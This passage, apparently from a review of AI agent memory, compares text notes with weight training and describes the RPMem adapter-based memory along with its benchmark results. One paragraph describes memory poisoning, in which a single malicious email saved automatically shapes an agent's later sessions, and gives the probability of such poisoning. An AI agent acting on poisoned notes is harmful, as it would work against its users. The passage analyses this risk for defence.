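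Xu and colleagues also appeal to complementary learning systems, a theory of the brain that McClelland and colleagues published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores particular episodes, and the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge from them, partly during sleep. Slow learning protects the neocortex from the kind of interference that McCloskey and Cohen had found in artificial networks. Xu and colleagues compare an agent's notes to the hippocampus and say that most agents have no counterpart to the neocortex. They argue that dreaming doesn't supply one because it rewrites notes without changing the weights.

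They also cite a 1981 study in which physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Both examples illustrate the distinction, but neither is evidence that a language model needs to change its weights to become an expert. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal of physics and may lack only a few notes about Lindholm.

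Xu and colleagues admit that they did not compare notes with weight training on a leading model under equal computing budgets. They say that existing comparisons favour one method or the other depending on the task, and that nobody has shown reliable large-scale training on an agent's experience. They also say that their claim about performance in a given field would be refuted if an agent with fixed weights consistently matched one with changing weights on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. *Continual-ARC* comes close to that test and partly supports their claim, but it used a small model and a stronger teacher.

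### The case for leaving the weights alone

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* takes the opposite position, that an agent can keep learning while its base model stays fixed. Its reason is that a single record is easier to correct or restore than a lesson spread across the weights.

Memento, a 2025 system, learns which past cases to show a model whose weights never change. Xu and colleagues accept that such systems keep improving without updates to the model that writes the answers, but they consider training the selection policy on experience a form of learning, which makes Memento a borderline case. The policy can still only choose among stored cases. If the model can't work out how two kinds of leave combine, better selection won't help unless one of the cases states the rule.

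Notes can also be programs, which an agent can run and test. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that stores all its knowledge in a folder of scripts and notes. People can read the whole folder, but its contents did not stay correct. When the game changed, all the models tested started a separate section of memory instead of reconciling old knowledge with new, and stale memory hurt later play until the researchers repaired it.

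The two kinds of memory carry different security risks. If an agent saves text from emails automatically, one malicious message can influence every later session. Xu and colleagues model the chance of at least one poisoned note after $N$ messages as $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that any one message gets through. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance after a thousand messages is 63%, assuming nobody detects or deletes anything. An operator can delete a poisoned note, but if an adapter has already been trained on it, the operator may have to roll back the whole adapter.

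Xu and colleagues recommend external stores for recent, changing or personal information, which covers nearly everything Ana tells her assistant. They would use weight training only for lessons that have proved useful, stored in separate adapters that an operator can switch off.

### A separate memory that becomes an adapter

*RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both approaches. Its system turns each conversation into a block of numbers, merges the blocks into one fixed-size memory, and converts that memory into a LoRA adapter for the model that answers.

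A language model whose weights never change reads the session, and a small network compresses the model's internal states into a fixed-size block $q_t$. The developers train this network, along with a decoder that produces the adapter, until the model with the adapter predicts nearly the same words as it does with the conversation in its prompt. After that, saving a session takes one pass through the network and no further training.

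A gate then merges the new block with the existing memory $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot q_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each number by its counterpart. The gate computes $z_t$, a value between 0 and 1 for each number, from the old memory and the new session. If a number is 0.8 in the old memory and 0.2 in the new block, and $z_t$ is 0.75, the result is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$.

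Each number in the memory is therefore a weighted average over all the sessions so far. If $z_t$ were always 0.9, a session's share would fall to 35% after ten more sessions and 0.2% after sixty. With the trained gate, a new session weakens older memories on the same subject more than memories on other subjects, so news about Ana's job should affect the Norvik memory more than the allergy memory. Sessions that open a new subject also last longer than those that add detail, and their surviving share was 6.6 times as large after 60 updates.

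An ordinary adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so a developer who switches models has to train a new one. With RPMem, the developer keeps the memory, the gate and the network that reads sessions, and trains only a new decoder. Zhao and colleagues tried this with four other models. Accuracy averaged 89.6% when they reused the existing parts and 76.0% when they trained everything from scratch on the same budget. When they switched models partway through a series of sessions, accuracy was 85.4% going from the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 to the 8-billion-weight one, and 76.0% going the other way.

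They compared RPMem with text memories using the larger of those models. PERMA tests how well a system tracks a user's preferences over many sessions. PrefEval states a preference, then tests it after 10, 70 or 300 turns of other conversation. LightMem extracts short text records, much as Mem0 does.

| Memory | PERMA | PrefEval, 10 turns | PrefEval, 70 turns | PrefEval, 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
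| RPMem | 85.5% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| LightMem | 48.4% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 73.5% |
| Mem0 | 49.8% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| Embedding search over the text | 55.5% | 59.3% | 54.6% | 50.7% |

Text scored higher on PrefEval at 10 and 70 turns, and the 1.3-point difference at 300 turns is small. RPMem's lead on PERMA is much larger but probably reflects more than memory. On the hardest part of PERMA, which has noisy conversations about several subjects, the model scored 54.6% with no memory, 65.5% with the correct facts in its prompt, and 80.6% with RPMem. Memory alone can't supply more than the correct facts, so the adapter must also have made the model better at using them or at answering this type of question. The gate had been trained on labelled questions from other users in the test.

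Getting that training data is a practical obstacle, because the operator of Ana's assistant would need questions with known answers from users like her. A gate trained on PERMA scored 38.1% on another benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, while a gate trained on PersonaMem-v2 scored 45.7%.

RPMem's clearest advantage is speed. After 64 sessions, it saved a new session in 0.04 seconds, while Mem0 took 12.6. It adds no text to the prompt, whereas Mem0 added about 440 tokens and the full history about 28,500. Its memory stays at 37 megabytes per user. Training the shared network took an estimated 338 hours of GPU time, but an operator only has to do this once. The adapter also made the model slightly worse on general tests, by 1.8 points on general knowledge, 1.4 on arithmetic and 3.8 on following instructions.

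Zhao and colleagues say that text remains valuable when a question needs precise evidence or a source. As with the weights, Ana can't trace a fact in RPMem's memory to its source, and there is no single entry to delete. An operator could remove the sessions that mention Norvik and rebuild the memory from the rest, but only if an external store still holds the transcripts. At 0.04 seconds a session, rebuilding from a year of daily conversations would take about 15 seconds, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.
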